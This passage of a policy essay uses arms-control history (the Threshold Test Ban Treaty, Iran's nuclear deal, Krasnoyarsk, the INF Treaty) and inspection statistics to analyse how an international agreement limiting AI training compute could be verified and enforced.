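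Monthly checks are worse than a check of the annual total at catching a gradual theft. Twelve monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one alarm against an honest operator in 46% of years. If the enforcer raises the alarm threshold until an honest operator faces a 5% risk over the whole year, the monthly checks catch the theft only 18% of the time, against 53% for the annual check. Monthly checks are much better at catching an abrupt theft. If the defector takes all 1,200 chips in one month, that month's check is almost certain to catch it, but the annual check still has only a 53% chance. An enforcer therefore needs both kinds of check, as the IAEA does.

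These figures assume a new error of 200 chips each month, as mistakes in the records of arrivals, repairs and scrap would produce. Errors in counting the stock do not build up in this way, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so every count except the first and last cancels out when inspectors add up the balances. If all the error came from counting the stock, the 12-month total would be as accurate as a single month's and would catch the theft almost every time. The enforcer would therefore gain more from reliable records of chips moving in and out than from more careful counts of chips on racks.

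Inspectors can count chips more precisely than they can measure how much computing the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which inspectors rerun samples of declared work and use power meters to estimate whether it accounts for everything the chips did. At a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a 1% error equals the output of 1,000 chips, enough to complete MIRI's forbidden run in 29 days. The paper lists estimating a cluster's expected output and power use as an unsolved problem. Its approach is meant for rules on thousands of chips running for months, and a limit as low as MIRI's requires much finer measurement.

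### Errors that do not average out

Adding up months of data helps reveal theft because random errors partly cancel. A bias is an error in the same direction every time, so it accumulates as fast as the theft does. Suppose the operator's software records 100 more scrapped chips each month than are really scrapped. The number of chips expected in stock then falls 100 too far each month, and a thief can take 100 a month without creating a shortfall. The chance of an alarm stays at 5% however long the enforcer collects data. The IAEA lists overstated shipments and discards among the ways to conceal a diversion.

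A bias in the other direction makes honest operators look guilty. If the software misses 100 scrapped chips a month, an honest operator seems to lose 100 chips a month. The 24-month check then wrongly flags that operator 79% of the time, and more data makes the false accusation more convincing.

To remove a bias, the enforcer has to compare the measurement with something it knows independently. For example, it could watch the operator destroy a batch of chips and check how many the software records. It can't safely treat the operator's average discrepancy in the first year as normal, because a theft already under way would become part of the baseline.

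### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over a biased measurement. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, though neither ratified the treaty until 1990.

The United States and the Soviet Union expected measurement problems, because even the country carrying out a nuclear test could not predict its yield exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces an understanding that the two countries reached at Soviet suggestion. Under it, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that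 it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. The understanding did not put a number on "slight", but a compute agreement with a similar tolerance would have to.

The United States and the Soviet Union each estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves that reached its instruments. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, American analysts had used US and French tests to work out how to convert wave size to yield, and had calibrated the result for Nevada. The hot, geologically young rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The cold, old rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so an explosion there looks larger than the same explosion in Nevada. Without a correction, the Americans would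 greatly overestimate Soviet yields.

Accusations of cheating followed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* estimated one Soviet explosion in September 1980 at 320 to 640 kilotons and called it a violation. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration repeated the finding in December 1985 (State Department, *National Security Decision Directive 260*). In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed what they called incorrect claims of cheating to the difference in geology.

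The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion from the pattern of tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests right at the limit, half its tests should measure slightly above it. Ten tests in 14 years is also fewer than one a year, which the understanding would have allowed if the breaches were slight, unintended and spread out.

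Officials usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the estimate for a true 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. Critics saw this as room to cheat. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a cheating state cannot exploit random error because it cannot know in advance which way the error will go. Suppose the estimates have no bias and the enforcer counts only readings above 300 kilotons as clear violations. A state that tests at 200 kilotons would produce such a reading about one time in eight. Over ten tests, its chance of producing at least one would be about 74%, compared with 22% for a state that tests at exactly 150 kilotons.

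A cheat could exploit a known bias, however, and critics suspected the Soviet Union of something like this. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year of Washington halving its estimates of them. If so, Moscow may have been adjusting its tests to the way Washington measured them. But an apparent rise in yields after such a change does not prove that any test exceeded the 150-kiloton limit.

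The treaty would have reduced the bias by obliging both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of calibration tests. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. The treaty also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other supplied.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The measurement used a cable in a nearby hole, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated from seismic waves alone that the Soviet explosion had a yield of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site result. New protocols then allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the Threshold Test Ban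 Treaty entered into force in December 1990.

This agreement between methods is the best evidence that the corrected seismic estimates were sound. But the studies that defended the Soviet record are less independent of one another than they look. Sykes sat on the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel, and Evernden took part in its workshops. Van der Vink and Paine later argued that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty for political ends, and one of them had directed the Office's study. Edward Ifft, deputy to the chief US negotiator in 1974, is more cautious. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, he writes that the British method, which gave lower yields for Soviet tests, eventually won acceptance, but that as far as he is aware, nobody knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit or how often the United States did so by accident.

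### Data centres too small to find

Accounting works only for chips the enforcer knows about. To find a hidden data centre, the enforcer has to pick out one building from many that look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold (10,000 H100-equivalents) is in effect the size below which this search is unlikely to succeed.

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled equipment, often with cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

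Electricity records are less useful on their own. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the size threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would therefore give inspectors many times more candidates to rule out, even before they considered other kinds of building.

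The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Missing all four is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about half, and the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The physical argument about cooling supports a floor somewhere in this region better than the program's results do.

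Inspectors can miss larger sites if they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They warn that this range is very uncertain. How much such a site matters depends on the agreement's training limit. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to pass the 10^27 FLOP limit in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals.

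Production records can also help estimate how many chips might be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are, in effect, the world's material unaccounted for, although Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of them to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many more and leave around a million untraced, which would limit how large a hidden cluster could be. A million chips would still be enough for more than 3,000 clusters of 320.

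Other sources of information do not depend on the size of the building. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, alongside devices built into or attached to the chips. They consider the layers largely independent, so one can catch what another misses. But a small site employs few people, so it has few potential whistleblowers.

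### Why inspections should be random

Even with good instruments, an enforcer can't inspect every site all the time. Game theorists use a model called the inspection game to study how often it should inspect. In a simple version, each month the enforcer decides whether to inspect a site and the operator decides whether to break the rules, neither knowing the other's choice. Suppose for now that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. The payoffs below are illustrative.

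| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer inspects | enforcer −1, operator 0 | enforcer −3, operator −10 |
| Enforcer stays away | enforcer 0, operator 0 | enforcer −10, operator +10 |

No fixed choice works for the enforcer. If it always inspects, the operator complies and the inspections are wasted effort, but if it never inspects, the operator violates. A predictable schedule is no better than never inspecting, because the operator can violate between inspections. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, which is easiest for an operator who knows the date.

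The enforcer therefore has to choose its dates at random and inspect often enough that a violation does not pay. The operator breaks even when the expected penalty equals the expected gain:

inspection rate × penalty = (1 − inspection rate) × gain

so the rate the enforcer must exceed is gain ÷ (gain + penalty). In the example this is 10 ÷ 20, or half. A larger penalty lowers it:

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Inspection rate needed | Inspections a month for 200 sites |
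|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 25% | 50 |
| 9 | 10% | 20 |
| 19 | 5% | 10 |

This saving depends on the enforcer keeping to the inspection rate. If it decides afresh each month, it will inspect only when it expects enough violations to justify the effort. With these payoffs, the enforcer ends up inspecting half the time and the operator violating one month in eight. A larger penalty leads the enforcer to inspect less but doesn't change the violation rate, which depends only on the enforcer's own payoffs. If the enforcer instead commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, the operator does best to comply, and the enforcer's average loss falls from 1.25 a month to about 0.5. A treaty could create this commitment by fixing the number of inspections and keeping the dates secret.

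Real inspections miss some violations, so a larger penalty is needed to deter them. In the chip example, checking one month's balance detects the theft 13% of the time. Even if the enforcer runs this check every month, the penalty has to be about seven times the gain to deter the theft. Checking the 12-month total detects it 53% of the time, so a penalty slightly smaller than the gain is enough.

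False alarms also weaken deterrence, because operators have less reason to comply if they may be punished anyway. If the enforcer punished every alarm, including those it would raise against an honest operator 5% of the time, the penalty in the monthly case would have to be more than 11 times the gain to deter theft. An enforcer with an imprecise count does better to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, for instance by checking serial numbers at the site, than as proof of theft.

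Random selection also requires a list of sites to select from. A hidden data centre is not on that list, so deterrence depends on the chance that someone finds it rather than on the inspection rate. If that chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain to deter a defector, who also has to believe that the enforcer would impose it.

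## Open breaches in small steps: Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran broke the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal openly, usually after announcing each step, and inspectors measured most of the breaches as they happened. Because detection was rarely in doubt, the case mainly shows how the other parties responded to breaches they knew about.

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was between Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, power-station fuel usually 3–5% and bomb material about 90%. From January 2016 Iran could enrich to 3.67% and hold 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the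 gas that enrichment centrifuges spin. It could run 5,060 older centrifuges at its Natanz plant but could not run any with uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. A Joint Commission of all the parties handled disputes and questions of interpretation.

### Two heavy-water overruns in 2016

The first breaches concerned heavy water. Some reactors use it to run on natural uranium, and these reactors are well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. The deal limited Iran's stock to 130 tonnes. On 17 February 2016, a month after the limits took effect, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes. They had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, which had left by 24 February, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace.

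The second overrun came after a warning. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) put the heavy water stock at 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The IAEA's head raised the matter with Iran's atomic energy chief on 2 November, and six days later inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. Iran promised to export 5 tonnes, then raised the amount to 11 and shipped it on 19 November. The IAEA checked the quantity at its destination in December.

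These excesses were 0.7% and 0.1% of the limit. State Department spokesman Mark Toner said he was "not certain" that the second was a formal violation, and stressed that Iran had not hidden it. The deal's wording left room for doubt because it gives 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and requires Iran to offer the surplus for export, but sets no deadline for exporting it.

Albright and Stricker (2016) argued in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal* that Iran had deliberately ignored the warning, but their own figures suggest that Iran had probably slowed production without stopping it. At the average rate they calculated, the plant would have added about a tonne between the October and November measurements. The stock grew by roughly a tenth of that.

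Albright and Stricker objected more strongly to a secret Joint Commission decision that let Iran store unsold heavy water in Oman, where Iran still owned it but it did not count towards the limit. Iran sent 81 tonnes there during the deal's first year. Otherwise, it would have had to dilute most of that or stop producing heavy water. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Purchases Iranian Heavy Water* (2016) reported that the United States also agreed to buy 32 tonnes for $8.6 million. Albright and Stricker date the decision to use Iranian heavy water to the weeks before the first overrun, so the purchase does not seem to have been a reward for it. Still, Iran could reasonably conclude that the other parties would rather find a buyer than enforce the limit.

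### The first steps after the American withdrawal

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. On 3 May 2019, the United States threatened to sanction anyone who helped Iran sell or exchange its surplus uranium, according to The Iran Primer. The deal relied on such exchanges to keep the stock under 300 kg. Without them, Iran had to dilute the surplus, stop enriching or exceed the limit.

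Five days later, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced in *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019) that Iran would no longer respect the limits on its stocks of uranium and heavy water. If the remaining parties did not restore Iran's banking and oil trade within 60 days, Iran would also drop the limit on enrichment levels. The council promised to resume Iran's commitments whenever the parties met its demands, and otherwise to suspend more commitments "step by step". According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal*, the Europeans rejected "any ultimatums" but did not indicate how they would respond to a breach.

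Iran's first overrun exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium by about 1%. The IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019) recorded a stockpile of 205.0 kg of uranium on 1 July, against a limit of 202.8 kg, the amount contained in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas. A week later the IAEA confirmed that Iran had enriched uranium above the deal's 3.67% cap, and Iran put the level at about 4.5%. According to Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, Russia called for restraint, the EU's foreign policy chief urged a return to full compliance, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on an Iranian procurement network.

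Iran could have undone both steps by diluting or exporting a few kilograms. The Iran Primer judged at the end of August that the breaches so far were reversible and had little effect on how long Iran would need to produce material for a bomb. But Iran had now seen the Europeans respond to two confirmed breaches only with statements.

In September, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all limits on centrifuge research and development. The IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019) reported that lines of advanced centrifuges that the deal had allowed only for testing were accumulating enriched uranium or ready to, and that Iran was installing more centrifuges. Iran had also started making rotor tubes, the spinning core of a centrifuge, partly from carbon fibre that the agency was not monitoring continuously. Iran could shut down the machines later, but its engineers would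 keep what they learned from running them.

In November Iran began enriching at Fordow. FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), written by critics of the deal, listed the move among several violations and described some of them as not fully reversible. That description fits the centrifuge work better than the Fordow enrichment, since uranium could be removed from Fordow fairly easily. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) and the EU replied that Iran's latest actions made their diplomacy increasingly difficult.

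### A dispute procedure that stopped halfway

On 5 January 2020 Iran dropped the last limit, on the number of centrifuges, but said it would keep cooperating with inspectors. Nine days later the E3 triggered the dispute mechanism in paragraph 36 of the deal. A complaint goes first to the Joint Commission and can then go to foreign ministers and an advisory panel. If it remains unresolved, the complaining party may stop meeting its own commitments or notify the UN Security Council, which can bring back the old UN sanctions. The Iran Primer called the E3's move the strongest European action up to then and said it allowed about 60 days for negotiation.

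The E3 now described the breaches as having "increasingly severe and non-reversible" implications. But Britain's foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, said they were using the mechanism to reinforce diplomacy, "not to abandon it", according to World Nuclear News' *European leaders trigger dispute mechanism of Iran nuclear deal*. Within two weeks, the EU's foreign policy chief extended the deadlines, and the E3 did not take the complaint to the Security Council.

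The E3 had reasons to hesitate. Iran had threatened a "strong and immediate response" to any referral. The sanctions would have returned all at once, which would probably have ended the deal the E3 wanted to save. A penalty that large was hard to use against a breach measured in kilograms, and it stayed hard to use as the breaches grew.

In August 2020 the United States tried to bring back the UN sanctions through the same provision, known as snapback. The E3 answered that Washington had given up the right to use it by leaving the deal, so its notification was "incapable of having legal effect" (E3, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2020). Iran thus learned that the government most willing to punish it could not use snapback, and that the governments able to use it were still unwilling to do so.

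### Enrichment to 20% and 60%

The next two steps followed attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. After assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the country to produce 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year. Iran notified the IAEA on 31 December and began enriching to that level at Fordow on 4 January 2021, with inspectors present. Its foreign minister called the measures "fully reversible" if every party complied in full, while the State Department called them "nuclear extortion", according to SpaceWar, a news site. President-elect Joe Biden, who had offered to return to diplomacy, was due to take office 16 days after enrichment to 20% began. In February Iran also stopped applying the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

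In April an explosion damaged the Natanz plant during talks in Vienna on reviving the deal. Iran blamed Israel and two days later announced that it was enriching uranium to 60%, as AFP's *Iran says production of 60% enriched uranium 'underway'* (2021) reported. By 17 April the IAEA had verified that production had begun, and Iran declared the enrichment level to be 55.3%. Iran was feeding uranium enriched to up to 5% into two sets of advanced centrifuges at once, which was not the method inspectors had watched it prepare three days earlier.

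Purity is a poor guide to how close each step brought Iran to a bomb, because most of the enrichment work comes early, when centrifuges have to remove a lot of uranium-238. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. The table uses the standard formula, starting from natural uranium and assuming that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | When Iran reached it | Work per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90% |
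|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | within the deal | 127 units | 59% |
| 4.5% | July 2019 | 138 units | 65% |
| 20% | January 2021 | 192 units | 89% |
| 60% | April 2021 | 209 units | 97% |

The move to 20% therefore accounted for far more of the remaining enrichment work than the move to 60%, though the second caused more alarm. Neither led the E3 to restore UN sanctions. The Vienna talks stalled in 2022, and Iran kept adding to its 60% stock.

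### Bombing, snapback and the position in late 2026

By 13 June 2025 that stock had reached an estimated 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, which are separate from the deal. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

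The E3 finally triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the old sanctions return 30 days after a party notifies the Council of serious non-performance, unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Because the vote is on continuing the relief, Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return. The E3 offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. No agreement followed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid.

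The E3 acted when they did largely because the right to restore the sanctions would have expired on 18 October, more than six years after the first uranium breach. They had kept this as a threat for as long as they could, and by the time they carried it out, Iran had the uranium and the inspectors had lost track of it.

Sanctions have not restored that visibility. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombing had spared, and Iran's ambassador blamed the attacks for the remaining obstacles (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to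 AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). As of mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The inspectors did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

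A Qatari and Pakistani proposal would restore the 3.67% cap on enrichment, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cites Al Arabiya (*US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Iran's security chief insists that the enriched uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

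### A remedy or a test of resolve

Iran has consistently called its steps a legal remedy. Paragraph 26 of the deal records its position that new sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and paragraph 36 gives a similar right to any party whose complaint goes unresolved. Its conduct in 2019 fitted that claim well. It waited a year after the American withdrawal, gave notice, let inspectors measure the result and began by exceeding limits by about 1%.

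The E3 said that Iran, contrary to its statements, had never triggered the dispute mechanism (Agence Europe's *Germany, France and United Kingdom trigger dispute resolution mechanism of nuclear agreement*). On their account, Iran had skipped the process that would have entitled it to the remedy. This objection was procedural, though. The United States had already left and reimposed sanctions, and the remaining parties had met repeatedly without restoring the trade Iran expected.

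The other reading is that Iran was seeking better terms and testing how far it could go. The Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* describes the July 2019 steps as leverage. The 60-day deadlines put pressure on the governments that had stayed in the deal, and the 2021 steps gave Iran more to trade in negotiations with a new American president. Uranium enriched to 60% has almost no ordinary civilian use, so it is hard to explain except as a bargaining chip, a move towards a weapon or retaliation for sabotage.

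The United States never lifted its sanctions in full after withdrawing from the deal, so the evidence about Iran's motives is indirect. If it had, Iran should have returned to the limits if its breaches were a remedy, or looked for reasons to delay if it was exploiting weak enforcement. The steps Iran took in 2019 fit the remedy reading better. Those of 2021 are better explained as an attempt to gain leverage, with the attacks on Iran's programme as a further motive. The 2016 overruns came before the American withdrawal, so they can't have been a remedy for it, but they were too small to prove much.

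The motive affects which response would work. An enforcer can end a breach meant as a remedy by restoring what the breaching party lost, but a breach meant to test resolve calls for a believable penalty. The E3 were badly placed to do either, because their companies feared American sanctions too much to restore the trade and they did not want to use their own penalty. Washington had reimposed its main sanctions before Iran's first step, so it had less left to threaten.

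Whatever Iran intended, it could learn something about the E3 from each mild response, much as in salami tactics. But Israel was never a party to the deal, and the United States had left it, so European patience was a poor guide to what either would do. The strikes alone don't show whether Iran misjudged the two countries, as Schelling thought the Soviet Union misjudged Washington over Cuba, or accepted the risk.

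### What Iran could not give back

Iran could reverse much of what it did by shipping heavy water abroad, diluting uranium and putting centrifuges into storage, and inspectors could weigh or count the result. Its claim in January 2021 that its measures were "fully reversible" was roughly true of material and equipment. But no agreement could remove the experience Iran gained from running advanced centrifuges for years or producing 60% uranium in a single step, and neither could bombing, though it destroyed machines.

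The enforcer also lost knowledge that later cooperation may not restore. Once Iran had made centrifuge parts outside continuous monitoring, inspectors could no longer be sure how many it had. The missing 440.9 kg raises the same problem on a larger scale. Even if Iran declared a stock now, the IAEA would have to work out what had happened to the material since June 2025 before it could confirm that the declaration was complete.

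In a compute agreement, unused undeclared chips are like Iran's surplus heavy water. A completed training run is closer to Iran's experience with centrifuges, because a defector could surrender every chip and keep the model. Stopping the run halfway would not undo it either, because developers save copies of the model during training and could resume from one on other chips. Inspectors cannot confirm that a developer has deleted every copy, whereas they can watch an operator dilute uranium.

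An enforcer would also have much less time to respond to a compute violation. Iran took 21 months to go from first holding more uranium than the deal allowed to enriching it to 60%. A defector with 320 H100s could finish the training run that MIRI's draft forbids in about 90 days. The Iran deal's dispute mechanism allowed about 60 days for negotiation, and snapback took another 30. An enforcer on that timetable would restore sanctions at about the time the model was finished, even if it discovered the run on the first day.

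## Acts with an innocent explanation

Iran's breaches were easy to establish because inspectors could weigh the uranium and compare it with the deal's limit. In other disputes the enforcer can see the act but cannot tell whether it breaks the rules, because that depends on its purpose. For example, a radar that tracks satellites can also track missiles, and a cluster that runs a model for users can also train one. The defector claims the lawful purpose, so the enforcer has to prove otherwise.

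An ambiguous act therefore suits the noncommittal probing that Schelling described. The enforcer may also doubt its own case. In an article kept in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), Senator Malcolm Wallop restated an argument by the strategist Fred Iklé that, unless the violator confesses, politicians in a democracy tend to fear that their evidence will not convince the public.

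### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum for compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It dealt with the SALT I agreements, signed that year, which were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limiting defences against missiles, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

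From 1975 the United States raised eight questions with the Soviet Union about its compliance with SALT I, according to documents in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). One concerned new silos at Soviet missile bases, which would have been illegal if they held missiles. The Soviet delegation said they were launch-control posts, and by 1977 American analysts agreed. Another concerned an air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The Soviet delegation denied any violation, but the activity stopped shortly afterwards.

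The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos could hide work from its satellites. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

The United States did not raise all of its suspicions in Geneva. In 1975 American analysts investigated whether the Soviet Union had blinded US satellites with something like a laser, and concluded that the satellites had detected fires from broken gas pipelines.

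In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. It admitted this before the United States raised it, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to keep new submarines out of sea trials until then. It kept both promises. An early admission and a remedy that disadvantages the party offering it are together good evidence of an honest delay.

The two witnesses who praised the commission, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, had both led its American side, and they testified while the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve a second treaty, SALT II. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, criticised the commission as a technical forum for ambiguities when "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. He argued that the Carter administration had settled its concerns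 by accepting what the Soviets had done.

The record supports Perle only in part. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a missile that Washington considered too large to count as "light". But the Soviets had rejected the American definition during the negotiations, so the deployment broke no agreed rule. In other cases the suspicious activity stopped, which is what an enforcer mainly wants. Privacy made this possible, but it also prevented other governments from seeing whether anyone had enforced the rules.

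Graybeal warned that putting off a compliance question could encourage the Soviets "to test our will". A compute agreement would need a forum for raising such questions, because the US–China incident channel has no published procedure for them.

### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence. It made an exception for space-tracking radars, which countries could build anywhere.

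In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, but cloud and long winter nights had delayed its discovery. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites.

The evidence against this explanation was strong. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the radar was identical to half a dozen Soviet early-warning radars on permitted sites, but it stood hundreds of miles from the Chinese border. Reagan (1987) wrote in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* that it closed the last gap in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles.

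In January 1984 the administration found that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty, according to the Reagan Library. By February 1985 it had dropped the qualifier and said that the Soviet Union "has violated" the treaty (Reagan's message, Reagan Library 1985). Outside government, Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thought the radar was an isolated case that the two sides could settle by negotiation.

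The United States was installing similar radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, and the Soviet Union argued in turn that the treaty forbade them outside American territory. The United States said it was modernising radars already there.

An internal Soviet memo of 21 November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, shows how the leadership meant to use the counter-charge. Six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that each side drop its complaints or freeze work on its radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They dismissed all the "other" American accusations as biased and false, which suggests they did not expect to win the argument about Krasnoyarsk.

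By then Moscow had announced a halt to construction and let an American congressional delegation tour the empty buildings. In 1988 it made public its offer to dismantle the radar, still on condition that the United States keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*), but Washington refused to bargain.

In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised President Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Los Angeles Times). American officials saw no dismantling until May 1990 (*Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

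The evidence had changed little since 1985, so it cannot explain the timing of the admission. The United States had insisted it would not conclude a strategic weapons treaty until the radar was gone, and Gorbachev wanted that treaty. He also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty because it restrained American space-based defences.

The Reagan administration had struggled to find a penalty. Officials preparing for a 1988 review of the treaty warned that declaring a serious breach and then doing nothing "may signal political weakness", according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. But the six-year dispute did little military harm, because the Soviet Union never put the radar into operation.

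### One missile and two launchers

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A party could still test a missile over those distances from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft.

In late 2018, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* described how Russia had exploited this exception. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, so the United States had to show that the same missile had flown from both launchers.

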